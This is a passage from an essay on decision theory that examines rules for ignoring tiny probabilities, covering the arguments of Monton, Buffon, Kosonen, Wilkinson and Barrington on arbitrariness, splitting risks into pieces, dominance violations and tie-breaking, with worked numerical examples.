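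Maximising expected value demands little if only people now alive count. A person with 40 years left who faces a one in 10 million chance of death loses about two minutes of life in expectation. Someone who maximised expected value would therefore ask each of the 8 billion people alive to give up no more than about two minutes to be rid of the device, which would bring nobody close to death. The demand could become heavy if the calculation also included everyone who might live later. With the 10¹⁷ future lives that Kent considered, even a chance at Monton's cutoff would amount to 50 expected deaths, and a large enough future would raise that to any number. People now alive, who have only one life each, could then fairly raise Monton's complaint.

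If each person may set her own cutoff, someone who runs a dangerous plant might use Buffon's 1 in 10,000 while the people around her use Monton's figure or ignore no risk, however small. Smith's principle doesn't settle whose cutoff should apply, because it covers only whether a decision is rational, and a person can rationally decide to do something that wrongs others.

Monton's own cutoff would seldom cause this conflict. A risk of one in 10 million is 200 million times larger than his cutoff, so he would count all 800 deaths. If an act gave each of 8 billion people a risk at his cutoff, the expected number of deaths would be 0.000004. A cutoff would have to be much higher than his to exclude an appreciable number of expected deaths among people now alive, and whoever proposed it would need a reason that still holds when the lives at risk are other people's.

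## 2019–2024: is every cutoff arbitrary?

Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 is 200 billion times as large as Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion. If an act gave each of 8 billion people a risk of death just below Buffon's cutoff, the expected number of deaths would be nearly 800,000. Buffon would ignore these deaths while Monton would count them, and neither could point to anything special about his own number.

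People who call such cutoffs arbitrary may mean either that nothing singles out one number as the right one, or that the principles of rational choice shouldn't change at any number, even one everybody accepted. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, treats these as separate objections. The distinction matters because an answer to one may not answer the other.

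### Looking for a number

In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Lundgren and Stefánsson discuss three ways to define a negligible risk, all of which the philosopher Martin Peterson had criticised in 2002. The simplest is to pick a round number, such as a lifetime risk of one in a million. Peterson asked why we should ignore that risk but not one of 1.00001 in a million. If 8 billion people face the risk, the expected deaths are 8,000 at the first level and 8,000.08 at the second. A regulator who ignores everything up to one in a million would count none of the deaths in the first case and all of them in the second.

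Some writers have based the cutoff on nature, as in the asteroid test for colliders, and call a man-made risk negligible if it is no larger than the natural risk of the same kind. But radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, is natural and causes lung cancer, and nobody thinks that makes the cancer negligible. Many man-made risks also have no natural counterpart.

Others have proposed that a risk is negligible if nobody could ever establish whether the harm had happened. Peterson answered with a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Suppose three substances each add half a percentage point to a person's chance of dying from some disease, and a different group of 1,000 people takes in each one. In the first group, nobody would otherwise have died of the disease, so investigators can name all five victims. In the second, 10 people would have died anyway, so investigators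 find 15 deaths and can't tell which five the substance caused. In the third, 100 would have died anyway, and investigators find about 105 deaths, which could easily be chance. Only the third substance's risk would count as negligible under the proposal, even though each substance kills five people.

Lundgren and Stefánsson add that no single number suits every population. If each of 100 people faces a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, that means 0.01 expected deaths, and ignoring the risk may seem reasonable. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a risk of 10⁻¹² to each would mean 100 million expected deaths, though Peterson wrote that nobody seems to doubt that a risk of that size is negligible.

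These examples suggest that which probabilities seem negligible to us depends partly on the total harm. One could therefore apply the cutoff to total expected harm, as Fiksel does when he calls a risk negligible if its probability times its severity is small enough. One reason for this rule is that ignoring a small expected loss can't do much expected harm on any one occasion. But the rule doesn't protect against Pascal's mugger, whose promise has a tiny probability of being kept and an enormous expected value.

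### Two roads

Suppose everyone did agree on a cutoff of one in a million. A commuter can take a perfectly safe train into town, or save $5 by driving. On Monday only the coast road is open, and driving on it has a 1.00001 in a million chance of killing her. On Tuesday only the inland road is open, and its risk is 0.99999 in a million. At $10 million per life, avoiding either risk is worth about $10, so someone who maximises expected value takes the train on both days.

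With the cutoff, the commuter takes the train on Monday because the danger of driving outweighs the saving. On Tuesday the danger counts for nothing, so she drives, and would do so even to save a penny. The chance of death on the two roads differs by 1 in 50 billion, a difference worth a fiftieth of a cent. If the train stopped running and both roads were open, she would pay a $10 toll to take the inland road instead of the coast road. She would then pay nothing to remove the remaining danger, even though it is 50,000 times as large as the difference she just paid to avoid.

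Moving the cutoff only moves the place where this happens. Rethink Priorities gives a similar example, in which a person with a cutoff of 1 in 100 million can choose one of two free missile launchers to stop an asteroid. She prefers a 50% chance of success to 49%, and 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, but she is indifferent between 1 in a billion and 1 in 2 billion because she treats both as zero. Few principles are more plausible than preferring the better chance of the same good result, and it's hard to see why this one would stop applying at 1 in 100 million. Some later versions of the rule use ignored chances to break ties, which fixes this case but not the commuter's.

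A defender of cutoffs might point out that matter also behaves differently at very small scales. Rethink Priorities replies that physicists can explain why its behavior changes at the scale of atoms, and roughly where the change begins. Nobody has offered a comparable explanation of why a chance of death should stop mattering at one in a million. Some recent defenders have given up the fixed number and instead draw the line based on the quality of the evidence or the abnormality of the event.

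### The gamble just above the line

A cutoff was meant to stop people from giving up something good for a tiny chance of something vast. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that probability has no natural threshold between high and low. Kosonen also credits them with the point that a cutoff seems to permit some objectionable gambles wherever it is set.

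Suppose someone sets no upper limit on value and has a cutoff just below 1 in 2 quadrillion. She can either save a million people for certain or take a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of saving slightly more than 2 × 10²¹. She must take the gamble, and the million people almost certainly die for nothing. If the chance were just below her cutoff, she would have to save the million, however many people the gamble might save. The two gambles are equally hopeless for all practical purposes, so any objection to taking one also applies to the other.

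A higher cutoff would rule out both, but not a similar gamble with a higher probability. With a cutoff just below one in a million, she must abandon the million people for a one in a million chance of saving slightly more than a trillion. Most people would call that reckless too. To exclude it she would have to raise the cutoff again, and once it reached 1 in 1,000 she would be ignoring risks that could kill 8 million of the people now alive.

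If gambles on both sides of a cutoff are wrong for the same reason, the cutoff can't explain why they are wrong. A defender of cutoffs can still fairly say that a rule that stops most Pascal's muggings is better than one that stops none.

### Small trade-offs, one after another

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that anyone with a cutoff must reject a very modest principle about trading probability for payoff. Rethink Priorities illustrates the principle with three options. The first saves one life for certain, the second saves 10 billion lives with probability 0.999999, and the third saves 10 billion times as many as the second with probability 0.999998. The second seems far better than the first, and the third far better than the second.

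Write (v, p) for a chance p of saving v lives, and otherwise nobody. The principle, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs, is that some fixed exchange of this kind is always an improvement. With the numbers in the example, for every v and p,

(10¹⁰ × v, 0.999999 × p) is better than (v, p)

After n repetitions of the exchange, the probability is 0.999999ⁿ, which falls below one in a million after about 13.8 million steps. By then the prize is a number of lives with about 138 million zeros. If each step is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. But someone with a cutoff of one in a million thinks the last step makes the gamble worthless, although it multiplies the prize by 10 billion and lowers the chance by only one part in a million.

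The devil's offers had the same structure, but Wilkinson's premise is weaker. It requires only that some rate of exchange between prize and probability, however generous, be good enough at every level of probability. No particular exchange has to be worthwhile, such as a tenfold gain for a 0.1% loss of probability. Anyone who rejects the premise must accept that there is some probability, perhaps unknown or vague, below which no prize is better than any prize offered above it.

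A defender of cutoffs may reject it, since the alternative is to let one person die for a nearly hopeless gamble. An argument by Beckstead and Thomas makes this harder. A machine will save 1,000 lives if somebody draws a golden ticket, which has a probability of 0.1. An engineer offers to replace it with one that saves 10,000, but one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves only 999. The replacement is surely better. The next machine saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 replacements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and none if it malfunctions.

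So a large enough gain made up for losing one hundredth of the chance of saving 1,000 lives. The reasoning is just as strong if the golden ticket has a probability of 1.005 in a million, just above the cutoff, and the last machine's chance of success is just below the cutoff. A defender of the cutoff must then say that at least one of the 1,000 replacements was no improvement, even though each saved ten times as many people in 99 cases out of 100 and at worst one person fewer.

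Both chains need prizes that can grow without limit. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, Wilkinson's series stops at its first step, which involves saving 10 billion. That limit weakens the argument against a cutoff for ordinary dangers, but it also rules out the mugger's enormous promises, which were the main reason for wanting a cutoff.

### A personal cutoff

Monton holds that the cutoff is a personal matter, within reason. If so, he and Buffon needn't disagree, since one may simply be more cautious than the other. Rethink Priorities finds this view fairly plausible, because decision theory is about getting people what they want, and people want different things. A deeper worry is that people may have no reason for the particular cutoffs they choose.

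Monton's cutoff follows from the $50 he would pay for the St Petersburg game if every dollar were worth the same to him. Each extra dollar halves the cutoff, so if he had said $40, it would be about 1,000 times higher. By the same method, someone who would pay $22 must ignore a one in 10 million chance of death, while someone who would pay $24 must count it. If 8 billion people face that chance, whether 800 deaths count depends on a two-dollar difference in what someone would pay for an imaginary game. Few people could say what they would pay to within two dollars, and it's hard to see why their answer should affect whether the deaths count.

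"Within reason" also needs a limit. A cutoff of 1 in 10 is presumably unreasonable, since it would let a person ignore the 1 in 11 risk of death from playing Russian roulette with an eleven-chambered revolver for a penny. If Buffon's 1 in 10,000 is reasonable, the limit lies somewhere between the two, and a defender of cutoffs has to say where.

Even a person with an excellent reason for her own cutoff would, like the commuter, treat two nearly identical roads in opposite ways. That is no less strange when the cutoff is personal.

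### A vague cutoff, or a range

Peterson proposed that the cutoff is vague, like the number of grains it takes to make Borel's pile of wheat. This would explain why risk analysts have never agreed about one in a million, although they can agree that some risks are clearly negligible and others clearly are not. Kosonen thinks vagueness may somewhat ease the problem of nearly identical gambles, since no exact probability would separate the acceptable gambles from the unacceptable ones.

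Vagueness seems a good answer to Peterson's question about 1.0 and 1.00001 in a million. But the commuter has to choose between the train and the road, and if the road's risk is borderline, knowing that doesn't help her choose.

She might decide that she may either count or ignore the risk in borderline cases, which turns the cutoff into a range, say from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 10 million. This is a problem when she chooses for others. A health planner with such a range could ignore a vaccine's risk when she likes the supplier and count it when she doesn't, without breaking the rule. The range also needs a justification for two limits instead of one.

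A better version gradually reduces the weight of a risk as its probability falls. A 1 in 100,000 chance of death would get its full weight, a one in a million chance might get half, and a one in 10 million chance would get none. The commuter's two roads would then be almost equally bad, and she would nearly always make the same choice about both. This removes the jump from everyday decisions, but the two endpoints and the curve between them all need to be justified.

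Fading the weight gradually doesn't answer Wilkinson's argument. The weight reaches zero at one in 10 million, so a gamble just below that probability is worth nothing however large the prize, while one just above it still has some value. If the weight instead keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, as under Buchak's rule, then unless value has an upper limit, a large enough prize can still make up for any low probability, and Pascal's mugger can succeed by promising enough.

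### Other lines that people draw

Scientists also use conventional cutoffs. A researcher with a 5% significance level rejects a hypothesis if her data fall among the least probable 5% of the results it allows. The choice of 5% is arbitrary, and particle physicists use a level of about 1 in 3.5 million for announcing a discovery. Rethink Priorities compares significance testing to ignoring very small probabilities, because people who do either knowingly accept some mistakes in order to follow a policy that is usually right.

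But a significance level has a known effect. At 5%, researchers wrongly reject about one in twenty true hypotheses, and they can choose a stricter level when mistakes would be serious. Rethink Priorities notes that people commonly accept that such practical considerations may influence the choice. Monton's rule ignores the stakes. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson also defended their method as a way to avoid being wrong too often "in the long run of experience". Monton argues for a cutoff on the grounds that one life has no long run, so he can hardly use their defence.

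Being usually right is also a poor standard when the mistakes are deaths. If someone performs the act that gives each of 8 billion people a one in 10 million chance of death, and assumes of each person that it won't kill them, she will be right about everyone except the roughly 800 people who die.

The law has arbitrary lines too. Legislators set the voting age at 18 because officials need a line they can apply without examining each voter, not because they believe anyone gains judgement overnight. A regulator could defend a line at one in a million in the same way, because her staff can't study every chemical. Lundgren and Stefánsson cite Mumpower's point that if tiny risks cost enough more to remove than larger ones, ignoring them can lead to the same decisions as a full comparison of costs and benefits. At $10 million per life, removing a one in 10 million risk is worth about $1 per person,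 so if removing it usually costs $20, the regulator loses little by ignoring it.

This is a sensible defence of a rule of thumb, but it depends on the $20. If a manufacturer finds a way to remove the risk for a penny, the regulator should make an exception, which she couldn't do if the risk really counted for nothing.

### Whose cutoff applies?

The reply that cutoffs are personal works best when the person who takes a risk also bears it. Suppose the dangerous plant whose owner uses Buffon's cutoff is a chemical plant that exposes each of a million neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death. If the owner's cutoff applies, none of the 50 expected deaths counts. Few people would accept a rule that lets more careless owners impose greater risks on others.

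Using each neighbour's own cutoff seems fairer, but it would give an owner a reason to build near people who worry less about risk. If half the neighbours share Buffon's cutoff and the other half would count the risk, 25 of the 50 deaths count. In a town of the same size where more people share Buffon's cutoff, fewer deaths would count, although just as many people would die. People who don't worry about a danger haven't agreed to let others impose it on them.

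Each person may have more than one cutoff. Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, cites psychological research suggesting that, for the same benefit, the public wants imposed risks to be 1,000 times smaller than chosen ones. That ratio is about the risks people accept, not those they ignore. If it carried over, someone who ignored a 1 in 10,000 chance of death on a ski slope would ignore only chances below 1 in 10 million from a chemical plant. The plant's owner would then need to know which risks his neighbours had chosen, and this isn't always clear. Finkel and Johnson, whose work Shrader-Frechette was reviewing, classed skiing as a voluntary risk and a lawnmower accident as an involuntary one, although people choose to use lawnmowers too.

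One way to protect everybody is to apply the strictest cutoff held by anyone at risk. But in a large population, somebody will refuse to ignore any risk at all, so the owner has to count every death, as if there were no cutoffs.

A government could instead ask the public and use a typical answer. Finkel and Johnson surveyed members of the public about which chance of a rapid, painful death from a consumer product they would consider "effectively zero", and Shrader-Frechette says the results support the usual cutoff of one in a million. But she has doubts about the method, partly because 30% of respondents in the survey about risk answered none of four elementary probability questions correctly, and another 43% answered only one or two. She also suspects that people who understand probability better may not believe that a chance above zero can be effectively zero. Finally, she questions whether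 any one level fits every situation, noting that the United States Environmental Protection Agency concluded that it could not identify a fixed level of acceptable risk for all cases.

Better questions and better-informed respondents would make the survey a more accurate record of what people think, but they wouldn't give the majority a right to decide for everyone else. Suppose a respondent told the researchers that she ignores no risk above one in a billion. She would face the same danger from the plant as her neighbours, and the government would leave her possible death out of its calculations because other people don't worry about theirs.

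## 2020–2023: one large risk divided into many small ones

A government that settled on a single cutoff for everyone would still have to decide which probabilities to compare with it. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding over a year. Its chance of exploding on any given day is then about 1 in 365,000. Under Daniel Bernoulli's cutoff of 1 in 100,000, an inspector who considers the whole year must count the danger, while one who considers each day separately may ignore it every day.

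People can also divide a risk by describing its outcomes in more detail, by considering one possible victim at a time, or by considering one person's contribution at a time. None of this changes the expected value, because the pieces add up to the same total. But someone who rounds each piece down to zero before adding gets a total of zero.

### Boris and Doris

Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. They want to test identical new missiles. The tests would be useful, but each missile has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning and hitting an occupied building. Boris's would hit a building with 100 civilians. Doris's would hit one of two buildings with equal probability, one holding 99 civilians and the other 101. Both commanders ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003.

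| Commander | Civilians killed | Probability | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris | 0 | 0.996 | Yes |
| Boris | 100 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Doris | 0 | 0.996 | Yes |
| Doris | 99 | 0.002 | No |
| Doris | 101 | 0.002 | No |

Boris must not fire, but Doris ignores both of her bad outcomes, treats the test as certain to be safe, and fires. Yet the two tests are equally likely to kill civilians, and a malfunction in either would kill 100 people on average.

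Barrington points out that the commanders face different situations, and that each description is right for its own situation. So it won't work to reply that Doris has described her choice in the wrong way.

A risk of any size can be ignored in this way. A missile might have a 90% chance of hitting an apartment block where anywhere from 1 to 301 people are at home, with each number equally likely. Each possible death toll then has a probability of 0.9/301, or about 0.00299. A commander with Doris's cutoff would ignore all 301 of them, leaving only the 10% chance that the missile works, which she would then rescale to certainty.

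The same thing can happen on an ordinary car journey. Rethink Priorities gives the example of someone deciding whether to wear a seat belt on a drive to the grocery store, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident. That chance is the sum of the chances of an accident in each inch of the drive. If the store is five miles away, the drive is 316,800 inches long, and the chance of an accident in any one inch is about 1 in 32 billion. A driver who treated these as separate outcomes would ignore every one and leave the belt off.

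### Which outcomes belong together?

The driver's mistake is easy to correct, because she doesn't care in which inch she crashes. Kosonen considers a rule that treats two outcomes as different only if the chooser prefers one to the other. Under this rule, the driver has to add up the chances of all the equally bad accidents, which gives 1 in 100,000 again.

Some rule of this kind is essential when many people are at risk. If 8 billion people each face an independent one in 10 million chance of death, every possible list of victims is extremely improbable. The most probable is the empty list, with a chance of about 1 in 10³⁴⁷. Any list with one name is 10 million times less likely, and longer lists are less likely still. Kosonen suggests that someone whose cutoff excludes every outcome might lower it until at least one counts. Here the first to count would be the outcome in which nobody dies,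 and after rescaling the probabilities they would be certain of it. Grouping equally bad outcomes prevents this, since 800 deaths are equally bad whoever the victims are, and the chance of exactly 800 deaths is about 1.4%.

But grouping doesn't necessarily stop Doris. An absolutist who thinks that any killing is infinitely bad may regard 99 deaths and 101 deaths as equally bad, in which case she will add the two chances, get 0.004, and hold her fire. A commander who thinks that 101 deaths are worse than 99 has to treat the outcomes separately, and so may ignore both chances. It would be perverse if caring more about the number of deaths allowed her to risk them.

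Grouping outcomes by value can also leave every group with a probability below the cutoff. If an act gave each of 8 billion people an independent 1 in 500 chance of death, it would kill about 16 million. But every exact death toll would have a probability below 1 in 10,000, so someone with Buffon's cutoff would have nothing left to compare, as in Pruss's game with random prizes. They could lower their cutoff for this case, but Kosonen notes that no cutoff above zero would help if every outcome had a probability of zero, as when an ideal dart can land on any of infinitely many points, each worth a different amount. She allows that such cases may be too rare in practice to worry about.

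Another repair is to lower the cutoff as the description becomes finer. Doris has two bad outcomes where Boris has one, so she would halve her cutoff to 0.0015 and not fire. Barrington replies with a third commander, Morris, whose safer missile has a malfunction probability just below the cutoff, say 0.0029, so he may fire. Suppose that Morris will also receive one of 400 equally likely prizes of different values if the test goes well. Each good outcome now has a probability of about 0.0025, so all his outcomes are below 0.003. He must lower the cutoff to about 0.0025 to have anything to compare, but then the 0.0029 chance of killing civilians counts and he must not fire. So Morris may test the missile if there is no prize but not if there is one, although the prize doesn't endanger anyone.

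Barrington thinks it is better to ask how likely the act is to violate the duty in any way. That probability is 0.004 for both Boris and Doris, and 0.0029 for Morris with or without a prize. This works well for absolutists, because their duty determines which outcomes to add together. Someone who just thinks that more deaths are worse has no duty to settle this, although she could start with the worst outcome and add up probabilities from there, as the tail rule does. Barrington also gives up the idea that small chances count for nothing. He would exclude acts that are too likely to violate a duty and maximise expected value over the rest, so Morris's 0.0029 would still count against firing.

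### One victim at a time

Kosonen's case of the shot fired over a crowd, which she calls *Celebratory Gunfire*, divides a risk among its possible victims. To put numbers on it, imagine 100,000 people in a square. Each has a 1 in 125,000 chance of being killed when the bullet lands, and each ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000. One bullet can kill only one of them, so the chance that somebody dies is the sum of the individual chances:

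100,000 × 1/125,000 = 0.8

Each person sets the danger to herself at zero and so prefers the shot for its few seconds of excitement, although somebody will probably die. This breaks the principle that what is better for each person is better overall, which philosophers call Ex Ante Pareto. ("Ex ante" means judged before anyone knows how things will turn out.)

The conflict comes entirely from the cutoff. At $10 million per life, a 1 in 125,000 chance of death is as bad as losing $80, which is surely more than a few seconds of excitement are worth. Without a cutoff, the shot is worse both for each person and overall.

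The philosopher Jacob Nebel had defended a limited form of the principle by adding people one at a time. He argued that if an option affects only one person and is better for her, it is better overall. Adding another person for whom it is also better can't reverse that verdict, he reasoned, so the principle holds for any number of people. Kosonen replied in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021) that adding a person can reverse the verdict, because a chance that is negligible for each individual may not be negligible for the population.

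The square shows how. With one person in it, the chance of a death is 1 in 125,000, which is below the cutoff, so the shot is better. With two people it is 1 in 62,500, which is above the cutoff and as bad as losing $160. The second person's arrival makes the shot wrong, even though she too thinks it is better for her. (Nebel's limited principle doesn't strictly cover the shot, because it applies only when nobody risks ending up worse off than others. Kosonen's reply concerns small chances of an excellent life, but they add up in the same way.)

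Kosonen accepts this mismatch as a consequence of ignoring small chances, but it is a serious drawback. If the people in the square voted on the shot, and each applied the same cutoff to her own risk of death, they would all approve it. An official who stopped it would have to explain that it was bad overall but not bad for any of them. Keeping the principle would be worse, though, because anyone could then inflict terrible harms for trivial benefits by spreading the risk across enough people.

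### One missile at a time

The person who fires into the air can work out that her shot will probably kill somebody, but when many people each contribute a little, no single act need have a large probability of causing anything. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with an asteroid that will end all life on Earth unless somebody deflects it. A billion people can each take a moderately costly action, such as launching a missile, and each action has an independent one in a billion chance of deflecting the asteroid. Each person ignores any chance below 1 in 100 million. Rethink Priorities credits the example to the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell and to Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023).

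If everyone launches, the chance that at least one missile succeeds is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.63

But each person would certainly lose something by launching, and she treats her chance of success as zero. So nobody launches, and the asteroid kills everyone. Someone who maximised expected value would launch. With 8 billion people on Earth, a single missile saves eight lives in expectation if nobody else launches, and about three if everybody else does.

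The problem can arise even if all of them care only about saving the Earth. Parfit called cases like this Each-We Dilemmas, because each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by those standards. Companies that each added a little to a shared danger, such as extinction from AI, could excuse themselves in a similar way.

Whether each person should launch also depends on what she ignores. In Kosonen's analysis, the asteroid may hit whatever she does, it may miss whatever she does, or her missile may make the difference. The chance of the last case is below the cutoff, and in the other two launching only costs her money, so she doesn't launch, whatever the others do. Under the naive rule, which applies the cutoff to the probability of each final outcome, the answer depends on what she expects the others to do. If she expects everyone else to launch, survival has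 a 63% chance, so she can't ignore it, and a tiny increase in that chance is worth paying for. If she expects nobody else to launch, survival has a one in a billion chance even if she launches, so she ignores it. People who follow the naive rule could therefore save the Earth, but only if they already expected one another to launch.

Kosonen proposes that each person should consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. On her two readings of this, people might choose cutoffs low enough that the dilemma doesn't arise, or they might add up the chances across everyone's choices and ignore none of them if the total exceeds the cutoff. Either way, people would launch the missiles.

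Her proposal does not require anyone to pay Pascal's mugger. If a googolplex of people met him and all paid, the chance that any of them would receive the vast reward would still be tiny, because it depends for all of them on whether he has magical powers. The missiles' chances of success are independent, so each further attempt adds to the overall chance. This seems to be the right distinction, and a cutoff applied to each choice separately can't make it.

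It is less clear why one person should act on what a group could do. Kosonen mentions several possible answers. One is that a group may have a reason to act, which gives each member a reason to do her part. Another is that people should perhaps follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. A third comes from evidential decision theory, which treats a person's choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Her decision to launch would be a sign that many others are launching. This third answer fails if the others are not enough like her.

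The proposal also needs a definition of the group. Kosonen imagines asteroids heading for many inhabited planets, each with one defence system that has a tiny chance of success. If every planet tries, at least one will probably survive. If each considers only its own chance, none tries and all perish. But if the people of Earth must take the other planets into account, whether they should defend themselves depends on whether strangers in another galaxy face asteroids too. This is very hard to believe, because neither planet can affect the other.

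If the group is small, dilemmas can still arise between its members and everyone outside it. If it is large enough, it may be that nobody can ever ignore a small chance. People also seldom know how many others face similar choices. Kosonen describes someone who thinks there is a tiny chance that countless others do. If this person ignores that possibility, the group is small and ignoring it was right, but if they take it into account, the group is huge and taking it into account was right. Kosonen leaves these problems open, but she argues that defenders of cutoffs can't drop the proposal, because without it they have no answer to the asteroid case.

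### One day at a time

A single person can divide a risk over her own life. Buffon and Condorcet both based their cutoffs on the chance of dying within a day, and a century has about 36,525 days. If someone faced a constant daily risk equal to either man's cutoff, and nothing else could kill her, her chance of dying within the century would be

Buffon: 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^36,525 ≈ 0.97

Condorcet: 1 − (1 − 1/144,768)^36,525 ≈ 0.22

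So a danger on the edge of what Buffon would ignore is almost certain to kill her in the end.

Buffon had no good reason to choose a day. The man of 56 who is calm about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within a day is presumably just as calm about the next hour, in which his chance is about 1 in 240,000. At the same daily rate, his chance of dying within a year is about 3.6%, which might well worry him. Buffon's method would have given cutoffs thousands of times apart, depending on the period he chose.

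Applying a cutoff to each day instead of a whole career can lead someone to accept a large risk. A worker can save a minute each morning by crossing a railway line, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed each time. That is below Buffon's cutoff, so he ignores the danger and crosses. Over 40 years of 250 working days, 10,000 crossings give him a 39% chance of being killed on the line and save him at most 10,000 minutes, or about a week. Maximizing expected value would rule out even the first crossing, because with 40 years left to live, he loses about 17 hours of life in expectation to save a minute.

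Monton and Nicholas Smith both hold that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together. The worker would then make one decision about 10,000 crossings, the 39% would count, and he would wait for the gate, which is clearly the right answer. But on the last morning before he retires, no later crossings remain and the earlier ones can no longer kill him. Kosonen asks whether someone in his position should still count a risk that he would ignore in a one-off choice. If he adds up only the crossings still to come, he may cross on his last two mornings and on none before, although the danger is the same every time. If he sticks to the original policy, he must count a risk he could have ignored had he never worked there. Kosonen adds that this approach assumes a rational person can commit herself in advance to later choices.

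It is also unclear which choices are relevantly similar. A worker who took a different shortcut each morning, each with the same 1 in 20,000 risk, would run the same 39% chance of being killed. If only crossings of the same railway line are grouped together, he may take every one of these shortcuts. But grouping all the avoidable dangers of his life gives a total risk far above any of the historical cutoffs, so he would not be allowed to ignore any of them.

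### What the repairs can and can't add up

| Repair | Outcomes in finer detail | One victim at a time | One contributor at a time | One occasion at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cutoff as outcomes multiply | Stops it, but a harmless prize can forbid an act | No | No | No |
| Group outcomes of equal value | Only if the outcomes are equally bad | Yes, if the chooser looks at the whole crowd | No | No |
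| Add up every way one act can kill | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Add up all the occasions in a policy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Add up what a group can do | No | No | Yes | No |

Lowering the cutoff as the number of outcomes grows doesn't help the people in the square, because each of them faces only two outcomes, being hit or not. Adding up all the ways one act can kill solves the case of the shot, because that single act carries the whole 80% risk. It doesn't solve the asteroid case, where no single launch matters much, or the railway line case, where no single crossing does. Applied to one act at a time, it also permits Jackson and Smith's marksman to shoot each skier individually but not to shoot both.

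If a chooser adopted all three kinds of adding up, nobody could hide a risk by dividing it, but she would seldom find a total small enough to ignore. A car trip with a 1 in 5 million chance of killing someone would count, because the people of a country make billions of such trips. The cutoff would therefore be useless for the everyday dangers Buffon and Borel had in mind.

The cutoff would still apply to dangers that don't accumulate. That is welcome in the mugger case, but not in the case of the device with a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone at once. If somebody switches it on only once, there are no other occasions or contributors to add, so a chooser with a cutoff of one in a million could follow every repair in the table and still treat the 800 expected deaths as zero. Parfit's rule, which also depends on the number of people affected, would require her to count them.

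## 2016–2024: repaired rules, dominance and money pumps

Adding up the pieces of a risk doesn't help when the whole risk is below the chooser's cutoff. Suppose two pills cure headaches equally well and cost the same. The white pill is perfectly safe, while the yellow pill kills one in 10 million people who take it. A customer who follows the naive rule with a cutoff of one in a million has no reason to choose the white pill.

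To state the rule exactly, let t be the cutoff. The value of an option X is

V(X) = Σ p(o) × v(o) ÷ Σ p(o)

where both sums include only outcomes whose probability is at least t, and dividing by the second does the rescaling. If a cure is worth $10 to the customer, the white pill is worth $10. The yellow pill is worth (0.9999999 × $10) ÷ 0.9999999, which is also $10.

| | The yellow pill would kill her (1 in 10 million) | It would not |
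|---|---|---|
| White pill | Cured | Cured |
| Yellow pill | Dies | Cured |

The white pill is better in one state and just as good in the other, so dominance requires her to prefer it. Kosonen treats a rule's failure to respect dominance as strong evidence against the rule. Kosonen quotes the philosopher Jeffrey Russell, who argues that we rank gambles in order to get better results, so a ranking that ignores a guarantee of better results defeats its purpose. If 8 billion people needed a pill and half of them happened to pick the yellow one, about 400 would die unnecessarily.

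### How small, and how bad

Someone who treats small risks as zero also ignores differences in their size. In a case from Barrington, a clinician disregards any chance below 1 in 500,000 of killing a patient. Each ordinary dose of her vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of being lethal. She finds that a certain chemical turns a dose bright pink and makes it a hundred times as likely to kill. The risk from a pink dose is 1 in 1 million, still below her cutoff, so she has no objection to injecting it.

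She could put the cutoff between the two risks, at 1 in 50 million. But if a safer vaccine then arrives, with a risk of one in a billion, she must lower the cutoff again to prefer it. That puts the ordinary dose's risk above the cutoff too. Barrington's clinician thinks killing a patient is infinitely bad, so she now ranks the ordinary dose below giving no vaccine, although she ranked it above giving none before the safer vaccine arrived. A clinician who gave killing a finite weight would avoid the reversal. But if she always lowers the cutoff until it stops hiding differences between her options, she is just maximising expected value.

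She also takes no account of how bad the ignored outcome would be. Barrington imagines a car with a device that sets off all the world's nuclear warheads if the driver hits someone. If the chance of hitting someone on the way to work is below the driver's cutoff, she will drive this car as willingly as an ordinary one.

Monton knew that his rule could violate dominance. Kosonen reports that Monton proposed adding dominance as a separate principle, which would make the customer take the white pill. He also argued that the violations shouldn't count against his rule, because orthodox theory also violates dominance when a possible state has a probability of zero. For example, a free ticket that pays $1 million if an ideal dart lands on one particular point has an expected value of zero, the same as having no ticket, although it might win and can't lose money. His point about consistency is fair,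 but people face one in 10 million risks every day and never have to make decisions about ideal dartboards.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that adding dominance also has no effect when one option almost dominates another. If the yellow pill costs a penny less, it is slightly better whenever it doesn't kill, so the white pill no longer dominates it. Under the rule, the customer should then buy the yellow pill.

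In Barrington's example, a surgeon must choose between two brain implants for a patient with severe depression. Either might cure her, depending on her genes, which the surgeon can't determine.

| State | Chance | Implant 1 | Implant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes suit implant 1 | 49.9% | Cured | No effect |
| Genes suit implant 2 | 49.9% | No effect | Cured |
| Implant malfunctions | 0.2% | Paralysed and still depressed | Paralysed but no longer depressed |

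Neither implant dominates the other, because each is better in one of the first two rows. A surgeon with a cutoff of 0.3% ignores the last row and finds them equally good, but she should obviously use implant 2.

### Breaking ties

Under the naive rule, the implants are tied, and so are the pills when they cost the same. An easy repair is to keep the naive rule but break ties by full expected value. Kosonen calls this lexical discounting, and Martin Smith also lets ignored risks break ties. The surgeon then uses implant 2, and the customer takes the white pill.

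The tie-breaking rule still violates dominance. In an example from Kosonen, a machine picks a random number from 1 to 100, and the chooser has a cutoff of 3%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

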